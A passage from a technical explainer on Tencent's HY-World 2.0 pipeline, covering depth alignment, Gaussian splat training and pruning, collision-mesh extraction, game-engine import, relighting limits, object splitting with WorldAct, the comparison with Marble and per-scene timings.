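Comparing the values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ directly would be misleading, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. A second frame with $\gamma = 0.44$ and $\beta = 0.08$ looks quite different from the first, but it puts the well at 1.92 metres instead of 2 and the wall at 5.26 instead of 5. The program therefore compares what the fits do to nine anchor depths $A_q$, spread evenly over the scene's depth range. For frame $i$, it calculates

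$$V_{i,q} = \gamma_i A_q + \beta_i, \qquad V_i^{\max} = \max_q \left|\frac{V_{i,q} - \hat V_q}{\hat V_q}\right|,$$

where $\hat V_q$ is the median result for anchor $q$ across all frames. A frame that follows the median at eight anchors but is 40% off at the ninth has a deviation of 0.4.

The program treats the 10% of frames with the largest deviations as outliers and gives each one the coefficients of the nearest good frame on the same camera path. If every frame on a path is an outlier, it discards that path's depth maps.

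Because the cut-off is a percentile, the program always replaces about 30 fits in a scene with 300 frames, however good they are. This does little harm when all the fits are similar, but if 25% of the fits are wrong, the program keeps at least 60% of the wrong ones. The test also can't detect an error that all the frames share, such as a misplaced wall in the panoramic cloud.

Finally, the program turns the aligned depth maps into points, adds them to the panoramic cloud, and thins out crowded areas by keeping fewer points in each small cube of space.

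### Why the team doesn't bend the frames

The alignment can't fix every mismatch with two numbers per frame, because they only move each point towards or away from the camera, never sideways. If WorldStereo 2.0 draws the edge of a car door 5 centimetres too far to the left in one keyframe, the alignment can't correct it.

*World Reconstruction From Inconsistent Views* (Höllein and Nießner, 2026) presents a method that can make such corrections, which the HY-World team calls video2world. It estimates depth with Depth Anything 3, then adds the frames to a growing 3D model one at a time. For each new frame, a small neural network gives every point its own slight rotation and shift, with a penalty when neighbouring points move differently. The door edge can therefore move into place without tearing the door apart. A second pass adjusts all the frames together to make the surfaces thinner.

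The method also keeps these corrections during splat training. It bends the scene back into each frame's distorted shape before comparing the two. Without this step, training would pull the Gaussians out of alignment again to match the inconsistent frames.

Höllein and Nießner found that the bending helped a good deal on views from SEVA, which generates views along chosen camera paths. When they allowed only rigid movements of whole frames, photometric consistency fell from 86.88 to 64.93 out of 100, averaged over four scenes. This score measures how closely neighbouring rendered frames match after a program corrects for the camera's movement.

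The HY-World team ran video2world and its own linear alignment on 300 views generated by WorldStereo 2.0, the most that video2world could fit in one H20's memory. Video2world took about five hours per scene, and linear alignment took less than two minutes. The team judged by eye that the point clouds were comparable and that its own finished scenes were more detailed.

The difference in speed is plausible. Höllein and Nießner report 25 minutes for aligning 50 images on an older A6000 GPU, and video2world processes frames in sequence, so its work is hard to split across GPUs. HY-World 2.0 runs its network on several GPUs, so the comparison may favour it somewhat. But even eight GPUs running for two minutes would use only 16 GPU-minutes, compared with 300 for video2world.

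The evidence on quality is weaker because the team published pictures but no scores, and the finished scenes differ in splat training as well as alignment. The team argues that it doesn't need to bend the frames because WorldStereo 2.0's views are much more consistent than SEVA's. That fits the poor results of rigid alignment in the test on SEVA views, but a fair check would add bending to HY-World 2.0's own pipeline and measure the gain.

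Neither method resolves contradictions about what is in the scene. In an example from Höllein and Nießner, a street lamp appears only when the generated camera returns to a place it has already passed. Their finished scene shows the lamp from both viewpoints, because training fits one static scene to all the pictures on average. The same would probably happen if the parked car had a taxi firm's logo in the views along one of WorldStereo 2.0's paths but not along another.

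### What each Gaussian stores

The merged point cloud provides the starting positions for the Gaussians. Each one has a centre (three numbers), a size along each of its own three axes (three), a rotation (four), an opacity (one) and a colour (three). The program builds the covariance matrix from the sizes and the rotation:

$$\Sigma_k = R_k S_k S_k^\top R_k^\top,$$

where $S_k$ has the sizes on its diagonal and $R_k$ is the rotation. A Gaussian for part of a wooden plank might measure 20 by 5 by 1 centimetres. Adjusting the matrix directly could produce something that isn't an ellipsoid at all, such as one with a negative squared width, and this construction rules that out.

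Standard Gaussian splatting lets each Gaussian's colour vary with the viewing angle, so that a highlight on wet stone can move as the viewer walks past. It describes the variation with spherical harmonics, a set of wave-like functions on a sphere, which typically takes 48 numbers per Gaussian. HY-World 2.0 gives each Gaussian one fixed colour, which takes three. The team found almost no variation with angle in its generated scenes, and allowing some produced strange colours from new viewpoints.

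Inconsistent pictures may explain those colours. If one keyframe shows a stone as grey from the north and another shows it as brown from the south, a colour that varies with angle can match both, but nothing determines what it should be from the east. Höllein and Nießner saw a related problem and froze the positions of their Gaussians before training the colour variation, so that the variation wouldn't absorb errors in the pictures.

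A fixed colour also saves space. At four bytes per number, 1.38 million Gaussians take up about 77 MB with 14 numbers each, but would take up about 326 MB with 59. However, reflections on a polished floor or a window can't move with the viewer, and any highlight in the keyframes becomes a fixed part of the surface.

### Where Gaussians may grow

The point cloud has too many points in some places and too few in others. A blank wall may have thousands more points than it needs, while the ivy on it has too few to show individual leaves. Thinning the cloud evenly removes the excess from the wall but makes the ivy even less detailed.

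Gaussian splatting normally solves this by adding Gaussians during training. If the optimiser keeps pushing a Gaussian far across the picture, the area probably has too little detail, and the program copies the Gaussian or splits it in two. This works for the ivy but not as well for the sky, which has no depth to hold new Gaussians in place. A patch of blue 3 metres in front of one camera can look exactly like the sky behind it, but when a visitor steps to the side, the patch shows up as a blue smear over the road.

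HY-World 2.0 therefore separates the starting points into sky and scene, and adds new Gaussians only to the scene. The team doesn't say how far away it places the sky. *GauStudio* (Ye, Nie and colleagues, 2024) had already reduced errors in outdoor scenes by giving the sky its own sphere around the rest of the model.

### Pruning with MaskGaussian

Growth alone would leave the scene with more than five million Gaussians. HY-World 2.0 removes the unnecessary ones with a method from *MaskGaussian* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Earlier methods scored each Gaussian at one moment in training and deleted those with low scores. But the rest of the scene kept changing, so a deleted Gaussian might have become useful later.

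MaskGaussian gives each Gaussian a probability of existing instead. Each time the program draws a training picture, it makes a random choice for every Gaussian, with a mask $M_k$ of 1 for present and 0 for absent. The blending formula becomes

$$c = \sum_k M_k\,c_k\,\sigma_k\,T_k, \qquad T_{k+1} = T_k(1 - M_k\sigma_k), \qquad T_1 = 1.$$

As before, $c_k$ is the colour and $T_k$ is the share of light that passes through the Gaussians in front. The opacity at the pixel, $\sigma_k$, is the Gaussian's own opacity multiplied by a factor that falls with distance from its centre. If the Gaussian's own opacity is 0.8, $\sigma_k$ is 0.8 at the centre and about 0.49 one standard deviation away.

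Suppose two Gaussians cover a pixel. The front one has brightness 1.0 and opacity 0.6, and the back one has brightness 0.2 and opacity 0.5. With both present, the pixel is

$$1.0 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.64.$$

When the front one is masked, no light is lost on the way to the back one, so the pixel's value is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

If the training picture has a brightness of 0.64 there, the front Gaussian should come back. The method can work this out even while the Gaussian is absent, because the effect of its mask on the pixel is

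$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial M_k} = \sigma_k T_k (c_k - b_k),$$

where $b_k$ is the colour that the Gaussians behind it would produce without it. For the front Gaussian, this is 0.6 × 1 × (1.0 − 0.10) = 0.54, exactly the difference between 0.64 and 0.10. Training therefore raises its probability of existing. If the program had masked the Gaussian by setting its opacity to zero, the renderer would have skipped it, and training would have had no information about what it could contribute.

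A penalty on the square of the average mask pushes the other way, toward removing Gaussians. The push weakens as Gaussians disappear, and is 4.5 times as strong when 90% of them are present as when 20% are.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues periodically use each Gaussian's probability to draw ten times whether it is present, and delete it if every draw comes up absent. A Gaussian with a 50% probability has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being deleted at each check, compared with about 90% for one with a 1% probability. HY-World 2.0 also deletes Gaussians whose probability stays close to zero, and its model card includes a modified version of the rendering library gsplat for this purpose.

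### What the training tries to match

The training pictures are the keyframes and the views cut from the panorama. For each one, the program renders the Gaussians from the same pose and adds up several kinds of error:

| Part of the loss | What it compares or penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | rendered and training pictures, by pixel difference, SSIM and LPIPS | makes the scene look like the pictures |
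| Depth | rendered depth and the aligned WorldMirror 2.0 depth | puts surfaces at the right distance |
| Normals | slopes in the rendered depth and normals from MoGe-2 | keeps walls and floors smooth |
| Shape | very long, thin Gaussians | prevents needles that stick out from new angles |
| Mask | the average share of Gaussians present | removes unnecessary Gaussians |

The colour part combines three measures because each is insensitive to some errors. A slight blur, for example, barely changes the pixel difference but lowers SSIM, which compares local contrast and structure.

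Colour alone leaves the geometry uncertain. A plain white wall looks the same in a picture whether its Gaussians are at 4 metres or scattered between 3 and 5. The depth loss prevents this scattering, but only the selected keyframes have aligned depth maps. Every training picture has normals, because MoGe-2 estimates them from each picture separately and they need no common scale.

### How much the pruning costs

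The HY-World team tested the growing and pruning on ten scenes, with 20 validation views each. Higher is better for PSNR and SSIM, and lower is better for LPIPS.

| Version | Gaussians (millions) | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the point cloud | 6.000 | **25.176** | **0.751** | **0.209** |
| Evenly thinned cloud | **1.000** | 24.504 | 0.720 | 0.276 |
| + growth | 5.254 | 25.158 | 0.750 | 0.210 |
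| + MaskGaussian | 1.383 | 25.017 | 0.747 | 0.216 |
| + no growth in the sky | 1.381 | 25.023 | 0.747 | 0.215 |

The final version uses 77% fewer Gaussians than the first and loses about 0.15 decibels. The typical brightness error per pixel rises from about 14.1 to 14.3 levels out of 255, which few people would notice. Compared with the evenly thinned cloud, the final version uses 38% more Gaussians, gains about half a decibel and reduces LPIPS from 0.276 to 0.215, so concentrating Gaussians in detailed areas works much better than spreading them evenly.

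The loss from pruning is larger than in the original tests of the method. Liu, Zhong and colleagues removed 62% and 68% of the Gaussians on two collections of real photographs and lost 0.02 decibels on each. HY-World 2.0 removes 74% in this step and loses 0.14 decibels. Rendering speed roughly doubled on both collections in the original tests. The HY-World team says that pruning speeds up rendering, but gives no frame rates. It also didn't test pruning the first version's six million Gaussians directly, which would have shown whether thinning the cloud and growing it again is worth the extra steps.

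Stopping growth in the sky barely changes the results in the table. Any benefit would be fewer blue smears visible from viewpoints that the validation views don't cover.

All of these scores measure how well the Gaussians reproduce generated pictures. No real street exists to compare with, so a high PSNR can't show that the geometry is right, and it can't fully show that the scene is consistent. Höllein and Nießner avoided PSNR in their evaluation because, when the input pictures contradict one another, a method can score higher by reproducing the contradictions. If a patch of stone has a brightness of 120 in one keyframe and 148 in another, a scene that shows it at 134 is wrong by 14 levels in both. The average error in the table is about that large, though nobody has measured how much of it comes from such disagreements.

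Höllein and Nießner instead rendered a sequence of frames from each finished scene and measured how well points and colours matched between frames. They also automatically scored sharpness and appearance. These tests don't need correct pictures to compare against, so the HY-World team could apply them to its ten scenes. The PSNR comparison is still good evidence for the narrower claim that most of the Gaussians add little to the picture.

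### Extracting a mesh

To make the collision mesh, HY-World 2.0 renders colour and depth from every training viewpoint and merges the results in a truncated signed distance function (TSDF). This is a 3D grid in which each cell stores its distance to the nearest surface, positive in front of the surface and negative behind it. The program truncates distances beyond a small margin so that a wall doesn't affect cells far from it.

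For example, suppose one depth render puts the wall at 4.00 metres. A cell at 3.98 metres gets a value of +2 centimetres, and the next cell, at 4.02 metres, gets −2. Another render puts the wall at 4.01 metres, which gives the same cells +3 and −1. The averages are +2.5 and −1.5, which puts the surface at 4.005 metres, where the value crosses zero. Averaging many views this way smooths out small errors.

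The marching cubes algorithm then finds the whole surface. It checks the signs at the eight corners of each small cube in the grid. Where the sign changes along an edge, it places a point at the estimated zero. It then joins these points into triangles. Ye and colleagues used the same general approach of rendering first and merging afterwards to make meshes from Gaussians.

The depth renders are a weak point because Gaussians are partly transparent. Suppose an ivy leaf 2 metres away contributes 60% of a pixel and the door behind it, at 4 metres, contributes 36%. If the renderer averages depth with the same weights, the result is 2.75 metres, where there is neither a leaf nor a door. Such points are usually inconsistent with views from other angles, but some can remain as lumps in mid-air.

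The size of the grid cells matters too. In *Poor mesh quality from 3DGS*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, one contributor found that 5-millimetre cells were too small for a room, because the program made a tiny surface around each Gaussian. Cells of 1 to 3 centimetres worked better, with a truncation margin three or four times as wide. The contributor also removed most of the mid-air noise by keeping only cells confirmed by at least three views or Gaussians. The HY-World team doesn't give its settings.

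HY-World 2.0 then cleans the mesh by deleting small disconnected pieces. This removes many of the floating lumps, but it could also remove a real object, such as a lantern hanging from a chain too thin for the grid to capture. Next, the program simplifies the remaining mesh. With 2-centimetre cells, a flat wall 4 metres wide and 3 metres high has about 60,000 triangles, although two would be enough. Merging most of them makes the file smaller and collision checks faster.

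## What can be loaded into Unity and Unreal Engine

The Gaussians show what the courtyard looks like, and a game engine handles them very differently from the collision mesh. What a developer can do with the courtyard therefore depends on which of the two a task needs.

The *HY-World 2.0* model card calls the output "fully editable" and says that the scenes load directly into the game engines Unity and Unreal Engine, the 3D modelling program Blender, and Nvidia's robot simulator Isaac Sim. It also lists "real physics collision" and "accurate lighting" as advantages over video models.

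### Which files a user gets

Tencent's documentation gives exact file names only for scenes that WorldMirror 2.0 reconstructs from photos or video. For generated worlds, the model card describes five scripts, the last of which trains and exports the Gaussians. None of the descriptions mentions a mesh, although the technical report explains how the system extracts one. Tencent promises the most in its launch post, which traeai reposted, where it lists "standard 3D exports including mesh, 3DGS, and point clouds".

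| Output | Reconstruction from photos or video | Generated world, open code | Launch post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians | `gaussians.ply` | exported by the last script | promised |
| Point cloud | `points.ply` | made along the way | promised |
| Mesh | not among the listed files | in the technical report, but not in the script descriptions | promised |

The launch post directs readers to apply for access to Tencent's hosted service. The model card links to the same service but doesn't list its download formats, so a developer who needs the collision mesh should check that the service provides it before starting a project.

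The first two files use PLY, an old format for 3D scans. A PLY file lists points, and each point can carry any set of numbers, so two `.ply` files may need different software. Many 3D programs can open `points.ply` as coloured dots. If they open `gaussians.ply`, they will probably show bare dots, because they don't interpret the sizes, rotations and opacities.

The usual splat file also stores some of its values in the form that suits training. If the file contains $o$, $\ell$ and $f$, the opacity, size and colour are

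$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1+e^{-o}}, \qquad s = e^{\ell}, \qquad c = 0.5 + 0.282\,f.$$

A Gaussian with an opacity of 0.8, a width of 5 centimetres and a red value of 0.7 therefore appears in the file as about 1.39, −3.00 and 0.71. An importer that used these numbers without converting them would give the Gaussian a negative width.

Other scene generators, including NVIDIA's *Lyra 2.0* (2026), also use PLY. The tutorial *Reconstructing a Gaussian Splat Radiance Field and High Quality Mesh*, from the reconstruction library fvdb-reality-capture, covers saving splats as PLY or as USDZ, a packaged form of the USD scene format. Some tools use SPZ, a compressed splat format. The Khronos Group, which maintains the glTF format for 3D models, has developed a glTF extension for splats.

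### Importing the courtyard into Unreal Engine

A game engine's standard renderer can draw solid objects in any order because it stores the distance of the nearest triangle so far at each pixel and discards anything farther away. Gaussian splats have to be blended from front to back, which means sorting a million or more of them as the camera moves. Unreal developers therefore use a plugin with its own splat renderer.

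The developer first imports the Gaussians through the plugin. The mesh goes through the engine's ordinary importer. Neither Unity nor Unreal reads PLY meshes by default, so the developer has to convert a `.ply` mesh in Blender first, for example to FBX.

The two copies then have to line up. WorldMirror 2.0 uses the camera convention of OpenCV, a computer-vision library, in which $x$ points right, $y$ down and $z$ forward. Unreal uses forward, right and up, in centimetres, while Unity uses right, up and forward, in metres. With the scene already scaled to metres, the conversions are

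$$(x, y, z) \;\to\; (100z,\; 100x,\; -100y) \text{ in Unreal}, \qquad (x, y, z) \;\to\; (x,\; -y,\; z) \text{ in Unity}.$$

A door handle 4 metres ahead of the camera, 2 metres to the right and half a metre below it has the OpenCV coordinates (2, 0.5, 4). In Unreal, these become (400, 200, −50). Plugins may convert the coordinates automatically, but the mesh comes through a different importer. If the importers use different conventions, the mesh that characters collide with could be a mirror image of the scene on screen.

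A reconstructed scene may also be tilted. According to the documentation, WorldMirror 2.0 converts any supplied camera poses to be relative to the first picture, so the first camera probably sets the axes of the whole scene. If the phone pointed 10° downwards in that picture, the courtyard floor would rise or fall by about 1.8 metres over 10 metres. The developer has to apply the same rotation to the Gaussians and the mesh to level the floor.

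Next, the developer makes the mesh invisible but leaves its collisions on. The *HY-World 2.0* technical report calls such a mesh a collision proxy. Finally, the developer adds a character, which the engine treats as an upright capsule for collisions. Gravity pulls the capsule onto the hidden floor, and the hidden walls stop it. When the character walks behind the well, the plugin has to compare the character's distance from the camera with that of each Gaussian so that the stones cover the character's legs.

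A coarse mesh can make a character appear to float above stairs. If each step is 17 centimetres high and 28 deep, simplification might replace the steps with a ramp that touches their front edges. The character can still climb the ramp, because its 31° slope is below Unreal's default limit of about 45°, but at the back of each step the character's feet are up to 17 centimetres above the visible stone. A mesh that keeps the steps would avoid this but need more triangles.

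The technical report includes pictures of characters on stairs and in indoor rooms, and describes the simplified mesh as a balance between physical plausibility and efficiency. The pictures support the claim that collisions work in at least some scenes, but they can't show how often a character gets stuck on an invisible lump or falls through a gap. A direct test would be to render depth from the Gaussians at many positions and measure the collision mesh's distance from the visible surface.

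### Three Unreal plugins compared

The plugin partly determines how the courtyard looks in the engine. In World Labs' *Gaussian Splats in Unreal*, Tyler Lewis tested three plugins with the same assets. World Labs makes Marble, a commercial rival of HY-World 2.0, so it benefits if more Unreal developers use splats, but it has no obvious reason to prefer one of these plugins.

| Plugin | Input | Strengths | Problems |
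|---|---|---|---|
| Akiya | one `.ply` file at a time | image quality, relighting, ease of use | shadows reduce speed and cause visible errors; several splat scenes together need extra care |
| VIVE Mars | `.ply` and `.spz` | speed, wider range of hardware, several splat scenes together | finished applications load slowly; some screen tearing |
| Volinga | its own Nvol assets | editing tools, lighting based on a mesh | more setup; packaging a project needs a Pro licence |

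Akiya and VIVE Mars import a scene as a Blueprint actor, an object that developers can connect to game logic in Unreal's visual scripting system. With Akiya, this makes it easy to pair the Gaussians with a collision mesh. VIVE Mars handles collision meshes separately. Volinga doesn't support Blueprint yet, which is a serious drawback for an interactive game.

World Labs concludes that none of the three yet combines Akiya's image quality, VIVE Mars's speed and Volinga's editing tools. It mentions Unreal Engine 5.8 as an opportunity for plugin developers and hopes that splats will eventually feel native to Unreal. "Directly importable" is therefore too strong for the Gaussians, but fair for a mesh in a standard format.

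Unity developers can use UnityGaussianSplatting, an open-source package by the graphics programmer Aras Pranckevičius. It converts a splat `.ply` into a Unity asset and has basic tools for selecting and deleting Gaussians. As in Unreal, developers must import the collision mesh separately.

### Light that is already in the colours

All three Unreal plugins offer some form of relighting, but they have to work with what the file contains. For a matt surface, the colour that a camera records is roughly

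$$c = a \times E,$$

where $a$ is the share of light that the material reflects and $E$ is the light that falls on it. HY-World 2.0 stores only $c$.

Suppose the courtyard is made of stone that reflects half the light. In the sun, with $E = 1$, its brightness is 0.5. In the shadow of the well, with $E = 0.3$, it is 0.15. A developer wants a night scene in which a lamp lights both places equally, with $E = 0.4$, so both should have a brightness of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But a plugin that multiplies the stored colours by the new light gets 0.2 for the first and 0.06 for the second, which leaves the afternoon shadow in the night scene.

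Relighting also requires surface directions, because a surface facing the lamp gets more light than one at an angle. A Gaussian has no surface, so Volinga can either approximate the direction or take it from a mesh. Lewis found that the mesh reduced the noise in the splats. HY-World 2.0's collision mesh could serve the same purpose, but only roughly, because simplification removes details such as the joints between stones.

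Ordinary game assets separate the material from the light. In physically based rendering (PBR), an object has image files for its base colour, its roughness and how metallic it is, and the engine uses them to calculate its appearance under any lighting. Tencent has a separate model, Hy3D, for such assets. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy3D 3.6 for professional 3D asset generation* (2026) reported the latest version on 27 November. According to TMTPost's *腾讯混元发布Hy3D 3.6，支持200万面与8K PBR贴图* ("Tencent Hunyuan releases Hy3D 3.6, supporting 2 million faces and 8K PBR textures"), Hy3D 3.6 turns text or pictures into meshes that have PBR materials and no holes.

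A developer could place a Hy3D bucket beside the courtyard's well. At night, the lamp would light the bucket correctly, but the paving under it would still show the afternoon's shadows.

"Accurate lighting" is therefore misleading for the scene itself. The courtyard's lighting comes from the generated images, and no step in the pipeline calculates where the sun is or how light bounces between the walls. It may look convincing as long as nobody changes the lighting.

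### What the physics covers

"Real physics collision" is more accurate. If a developer adds a ball and throws it at the courtyard wall, the engine calculates its flight and bounce. How realistic the result is depends on the engine's physics and the shape of the mesh.

However, the courtyard is one fixed body, so the door can't open and the bucket that HY-World 2.0 generated can't tip over. The files also don't give any object a weight. A single mesh without separate materials has the same friction everywhere, so a character would walk on a wet patch of paving as if it were dry.

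The launch post's phrase, "physics-aware movement and collision support", is more accurate. Tencent also promises "zero-error control" in the model card. That is reasonable for the camera, since the engine calculates each new pose exactly. A character on the ramp that replaced the stairs also moves precisely, but along the wrong surface.

### WorldLens and the character mode

Tencent has built its own software, WorldLens, for putting a character into these scenes. The technical report's abstract describes it as a rendering platform for Gaussians with automatic lighting, collision detection and support for characters, and the conclusion also mentions lighting control. The report has no section on WorldLens, and the table of contents in the copy of *HY-World 2.0* on Tencent's project site doesn't list one. The model card's open-source plan doesn't include WorldLens either.

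On the hosted service, users can explore a scene in first person or steer a character in third person. This mode probably runs on WorldLens, though Tencent doesn't say so. A developer who exports the courtyard to Unity has to set up the character, its controls and its collisions again.

The abstract calls WorldLens "engine-agnostic", which suggests that it isn't tied to Unity or Unreal. It also mentions "training-rendering co-design", which may mean that the training program and the viewer draw Gaussians by the same rules, so the scene looks the same in both.

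The lighting feature is easier to interpret. The abstract calls it IBL, or image-based lighting, which uses a picture of the surroundings as the source of light. For a surface that faces direction $n$, the light it receives is

$$E(n) = \int L(\omega)\,\max(0,\; n\cdot\omega)\,d\omega,$$

where $L(\omega)$ is the brightness of the surroundings in direction $\omega$. HY-World 2.0 already has a suitable picture in the panorama. If the character turns towards a red brick wall, the light on their face becomes redder, which helps the character look like part of the scene.

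A panorama from one position can't provide the right light everywhere. If the character walks into a dark passage, the panorama's sky would still light them from above, unless WorldLens corrects for this. An ordinary PNG, the format in the model card's example code, also can't record how bright the sun is. The sun is more than 100,000 times as bright as blue sky, but the PNG stores it as plain white, the same as a white cloud. Because the sun covers only about 1/100,000 of the sky, it would contribute almost no light if the program used those pixel values without correction, and the character would look as if the day were overcast.

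Image-based lighting of this kind would explain part of the model card's claim about accurate lighting, because it lights the character to match the scene. It doesn't remove the lighting already baked into the Gaussians.

### Moving one object

A developer can crop the courtyard, recolour it, delete Gaussians or add new objects, which makes it much more editable than a video. Moving the well 2 metres to the left is far harder than any of these edits.

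To remove the well, the developer first has to identify its Gaussians, which aren't labeled by object. WorldNav outlines the main landmarks when it plans the camera paths, but the technical report describes no step that uses those outlines to label the Gaussians. Removing the well leaves a hole in the paving because no camera saw the ground underneath. The shadow also remains, and characters will keep bumping into the well's shape in the collision mesh.

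In this respect, version 2.0 is a step back from version 1.0, which gave foreground objects their own meshes.

*WorldAct* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to split such scenes into objects after generation. The system first renders a video along a path through the scene. A vision-language model uses frames from the video to list things a person might want to move, such as a jar or a pillow. SAM3 then outlines each one throughout the video.

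To transfer the outlines to the Gaussians, the system gives Gaussian $i$ a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 for each object. It renders the scores as if they were colours and adjusts them to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_r \bigl[-M(r)\,\hat M(r) + \lambda\,(1-M(r))\,\hat M(r)\bigr], \qquad \hat M(r) = \sum_i w_i(r)\,s_i.$$

$M(r)$ is 1 if pixel $r$ is inside the object's outline and 0 otherwise, and $w_i(r)$ is how much the Gaussian contributes to that pixel. Suppose a Gaussian on a chair leg contributes a total of 3 to pixels inside the chair's outline and 1 to pixels outside it. With $\lambda = 1$, raising its score by 0.1 changes the loss by −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, so minimizing the loss raises the score. A floor Gaussian that contributes 1 inside the outline and 3 outside gets a lower score. The system assigns every Gaussian whose score is above a threshold to the chair.

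The extracted chair usually has holes where it touched the floor or faced a wall, so Hu and colleagues use it only to mark where the chair goes. They pick the clearest view of the chair and use SAM3D, a model that builds objects from a single picture, to generate a complete one. Another program paints the missing floor into the video, and a depth network turns the painted areas into new Gaussians. The system then builds a collision mesh for the empty room and flattens its floors and walls.

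Finally, it puts the new chair back and adjusts its position, rotation and size until its outline matches the original views, with penalties if the chair hovers above the floor or sinks into it.

Hu and colleagues tested this on six indoor scenes from Marble and four scenes from HY-World 2.0. On the HY-World scenes, the system extracted 70.97% of the objects that people had marked as movable, and the rest remained part of the background. Without the vision-language model's guidance, it extracted only 8.10%. With only four scenes tested, the 70.97% figure could be quite different for a garden or a street.

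Twenty people rated the results on the Marble scenes from 1 to 5. The regenerated objects scored 3.75 for overall quality, compared with 2.49 for the originals. The score for the complete scenes fell slightly, from 4.41 to 4.13, and their naturalness score fell from 4.20 to 3.78. This trade-off is reasonable for a game in which the player picks things up, but poor for a scene that people only look at.

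There was no human study of the HY-World scenes. An automatic measure of their picture quality hardly changed, from 0.3924 to 0.3951. In a comparison using one picture per scene, the converted scenes had a PSNR of 25.53 decibels relative to the original renderings, or a typical difference of about 14 levels out of 255.

A conversion takes about an hour on one RTX 3090, an older consumer graphics card. The objects come without physical properties, so somebody has to enter each one's mass and friction by hand. Every object is also rigid, so a chair can slide across the room but a cupboard door can't swing open.

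Even so, the result can be enough to train a robot in simulation. Hu and colleagues put a robot arm into a converted scene in Isaac Sim and asked an existing control model to pick up a cup and a thin bottle. The model failed all ten attempts with each object. They then used a scripted controller to collect 24 successful grasps of each object, and trained a separate version of the model for each object on 20 of them. The new versions picked up the cup in all ten attempts and the bottle in seven of ten. The original HY-World files couldn't be used for this because they contain no cup that the gripper could lift.

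Hyper3D WorldGen, from September 2026, builds a scene from separate assets, so developers don't need to split it up afterward. The well would be a separate object, so a developer could move it without cutting it out of the courtyard, and the ground beneath it could already exist. Hu and colleagues note that methods which assemble scenes from objects often rely on a limited set of views or ready-made assets, and have difficulty producing large, photorealistic places that look right from every side, but they didn't test Hyper3D WorldGen. Separate assets are still the more natural starting point for a game in which the player rearranges furniture, while HY-World 2.0 is better suited to surroundings that don't move.

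## How well the whole system works and what was released

Tencent scored the separate stages of HY-World 2.0, but it compared the finished scenes with those from World Labs' Marble only in pictures. Marble is a competing system that also produces Gaussian scenes.

### The comparison with Marble

The HY-World team compared HY-World 2.0 with Marble 1.0 by starting both systems from the same panorama, or from the same ordinary picture, which each system turned into its own panorama. The team then showed views of the finished scenes side by side. It used Marble 1.0 as it stood on 30 March 2026, 17 days before Tencent released HY-World 2.0.

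The technical report *HY-World 2.0* concludes that Marble usually departs from its input, even in areas the panorama or picture shows clearly. It also finds severe blurring and missing geometry in Marble's scenes when the viewpoint changes a lot. Its examples include fences, cars, furniture, mountains and arcade machines. The team writes that its own system "outperforms Marble" in detail and geometric consistency, but the abstract calls the results only "comparable". The abstract's wording is easier to defend because the team gives no scores for this comparison and used no blind raters.

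Starting from the same panorama is the cleaner of the two tests because it leaves out panorama generation. If the panorama shows a window and the finished scene has a door there, the later stages must have changed it. HY-World 2.0 has an advantage here because it trains its Gaussians on views cut from the panorama. A close match would matter a good deal to a studio that has already approved a panorama, though someone with only a rough idea for a courtyard might not care if Marble moves a window.

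When both systems start from an ordinary picture, a flaw such as a blurred wall could come from any stage. In the caption for this test, the team claims that HY-World 2.0 follows the input more closely and produces more complete scenes, but claims only "comparable quality".

The team could have measured how closely both finished scenes matched the panorama by rendering them from the panorama's viewpoint and calculating the PSNR against it. This would have taken little extra work, since the team already used PSNR to test its own splat training.

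Quality farther from the starting point is harder to score because no correct picture exists. Human judges can still compare the scenes, but the choice of examples matters. If the two systems were equally good and the team made 40 scenes with each, HY-World 2.0 would look better in about 20 of them, more than enough to fill two pages. Viewpoint matters too. Views from above the roofs suit HY-World 2.0 because it plans aerial paths to cover them. A fairer test would pick the scenes at random, fix the viewpoints in advance, and hide from the judges which system made which scene.

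It would also need a reasonable number of scenes. With only eight, if raters were equally likely to prefer either system in each scene, HY-World 2.0 would still win six or more about 14% of the time.

The same caution applies to *Valerant*'s test, where people chose HY-World 2.0 in one-sixth of cases. If that means one judgement in six, the evidence is weak, because HY-World 2.0 would do at least that badly about 11% of the time even if the two systems were equally good. If it means five in 30, that chance falls to about 1 in 6,000.

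Marble reached versions 1.1 and 1.1 Plus after Tencent's test, according to Rubloff in *Scenario Adds Hosted 3D Gaussian Splat Generation With Tencent HY World*. Tencent's pictures therefore don't show how HY-World 2.0 compares with the current Marble.

An outsider could repeat the test fairly easily. Rubloff reports that Scenario, a platform that game studios use to generate artwork, offers both HY-World 2.0 and Marble for turning a panorama into Gaussians. The tester could give both models the same 50 panoramas and have people rate the results without knowing which model produced them.

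### Twelve minutes per scene

The team timed each part of the pipeline on Nvidia H20 GPUs.

| Part | Time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Panorama | 15 s | 2% |
| Path planning | 182 s | 26% |
| Generating keyframes | 286 s | 40% |
| Reconstruction and alignment | 102 s | 14% |
| Training the Gaussians | 127 s | 18% |
| Total | 712 s | 100% |

The timings total 11 minutes and 52 seconds, although the text of the technical report gives 10 minutes. They have no separate entry for extracting the collision mesh, so a scene that a character can walk through may take a little longer.

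The team doesn't give the number of GPUs, which makes it impossible to calculate the cost of a scene. With $N$ GPUs at a price of $p$ per GPU-hour, the cost is

$$C = \frac{712}{3600}\,N\,p \approx 0.2\,N\,p.$$

One GPU would make it 0.2 GPU-hours and eight would make it 1.6.

Eight GPUs is a plausible guess. The distilled WorldStereo 1.0 took Zhang and colleagues 9 seconds per clip on eight H20s. At that speed, 286 seconds is enough for about 32 clips, close to WorldNav's maximum of 35 paths. But version 2.0 has other speed improvements, and the team doesn't say how many paths the timed scene had.

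The improvements include sequence parallelism, which splits the tokens of one job across several GPUs, and using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones for part of the calculation. SageAttention2 speeds up the attention layers with lower-precision arithmetic. Step caching reuses some results from one denoising step in the next. It probably helps the panorama model more than the distilled WorldStereo 2.0, which takes only four steps.

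Adding GPUs would shorten the wait only up to a point. The team lists panorama generation, WorldStereo 2.0 and WorldMirror 2.0 among the parts it splits across GPUs. If planning and splat training stay at their present 309 seconds together, and everything else runs $k$ times as fast, the total is

$$T = 309 + \frac{403}{k}\ \text{seconds}.$$

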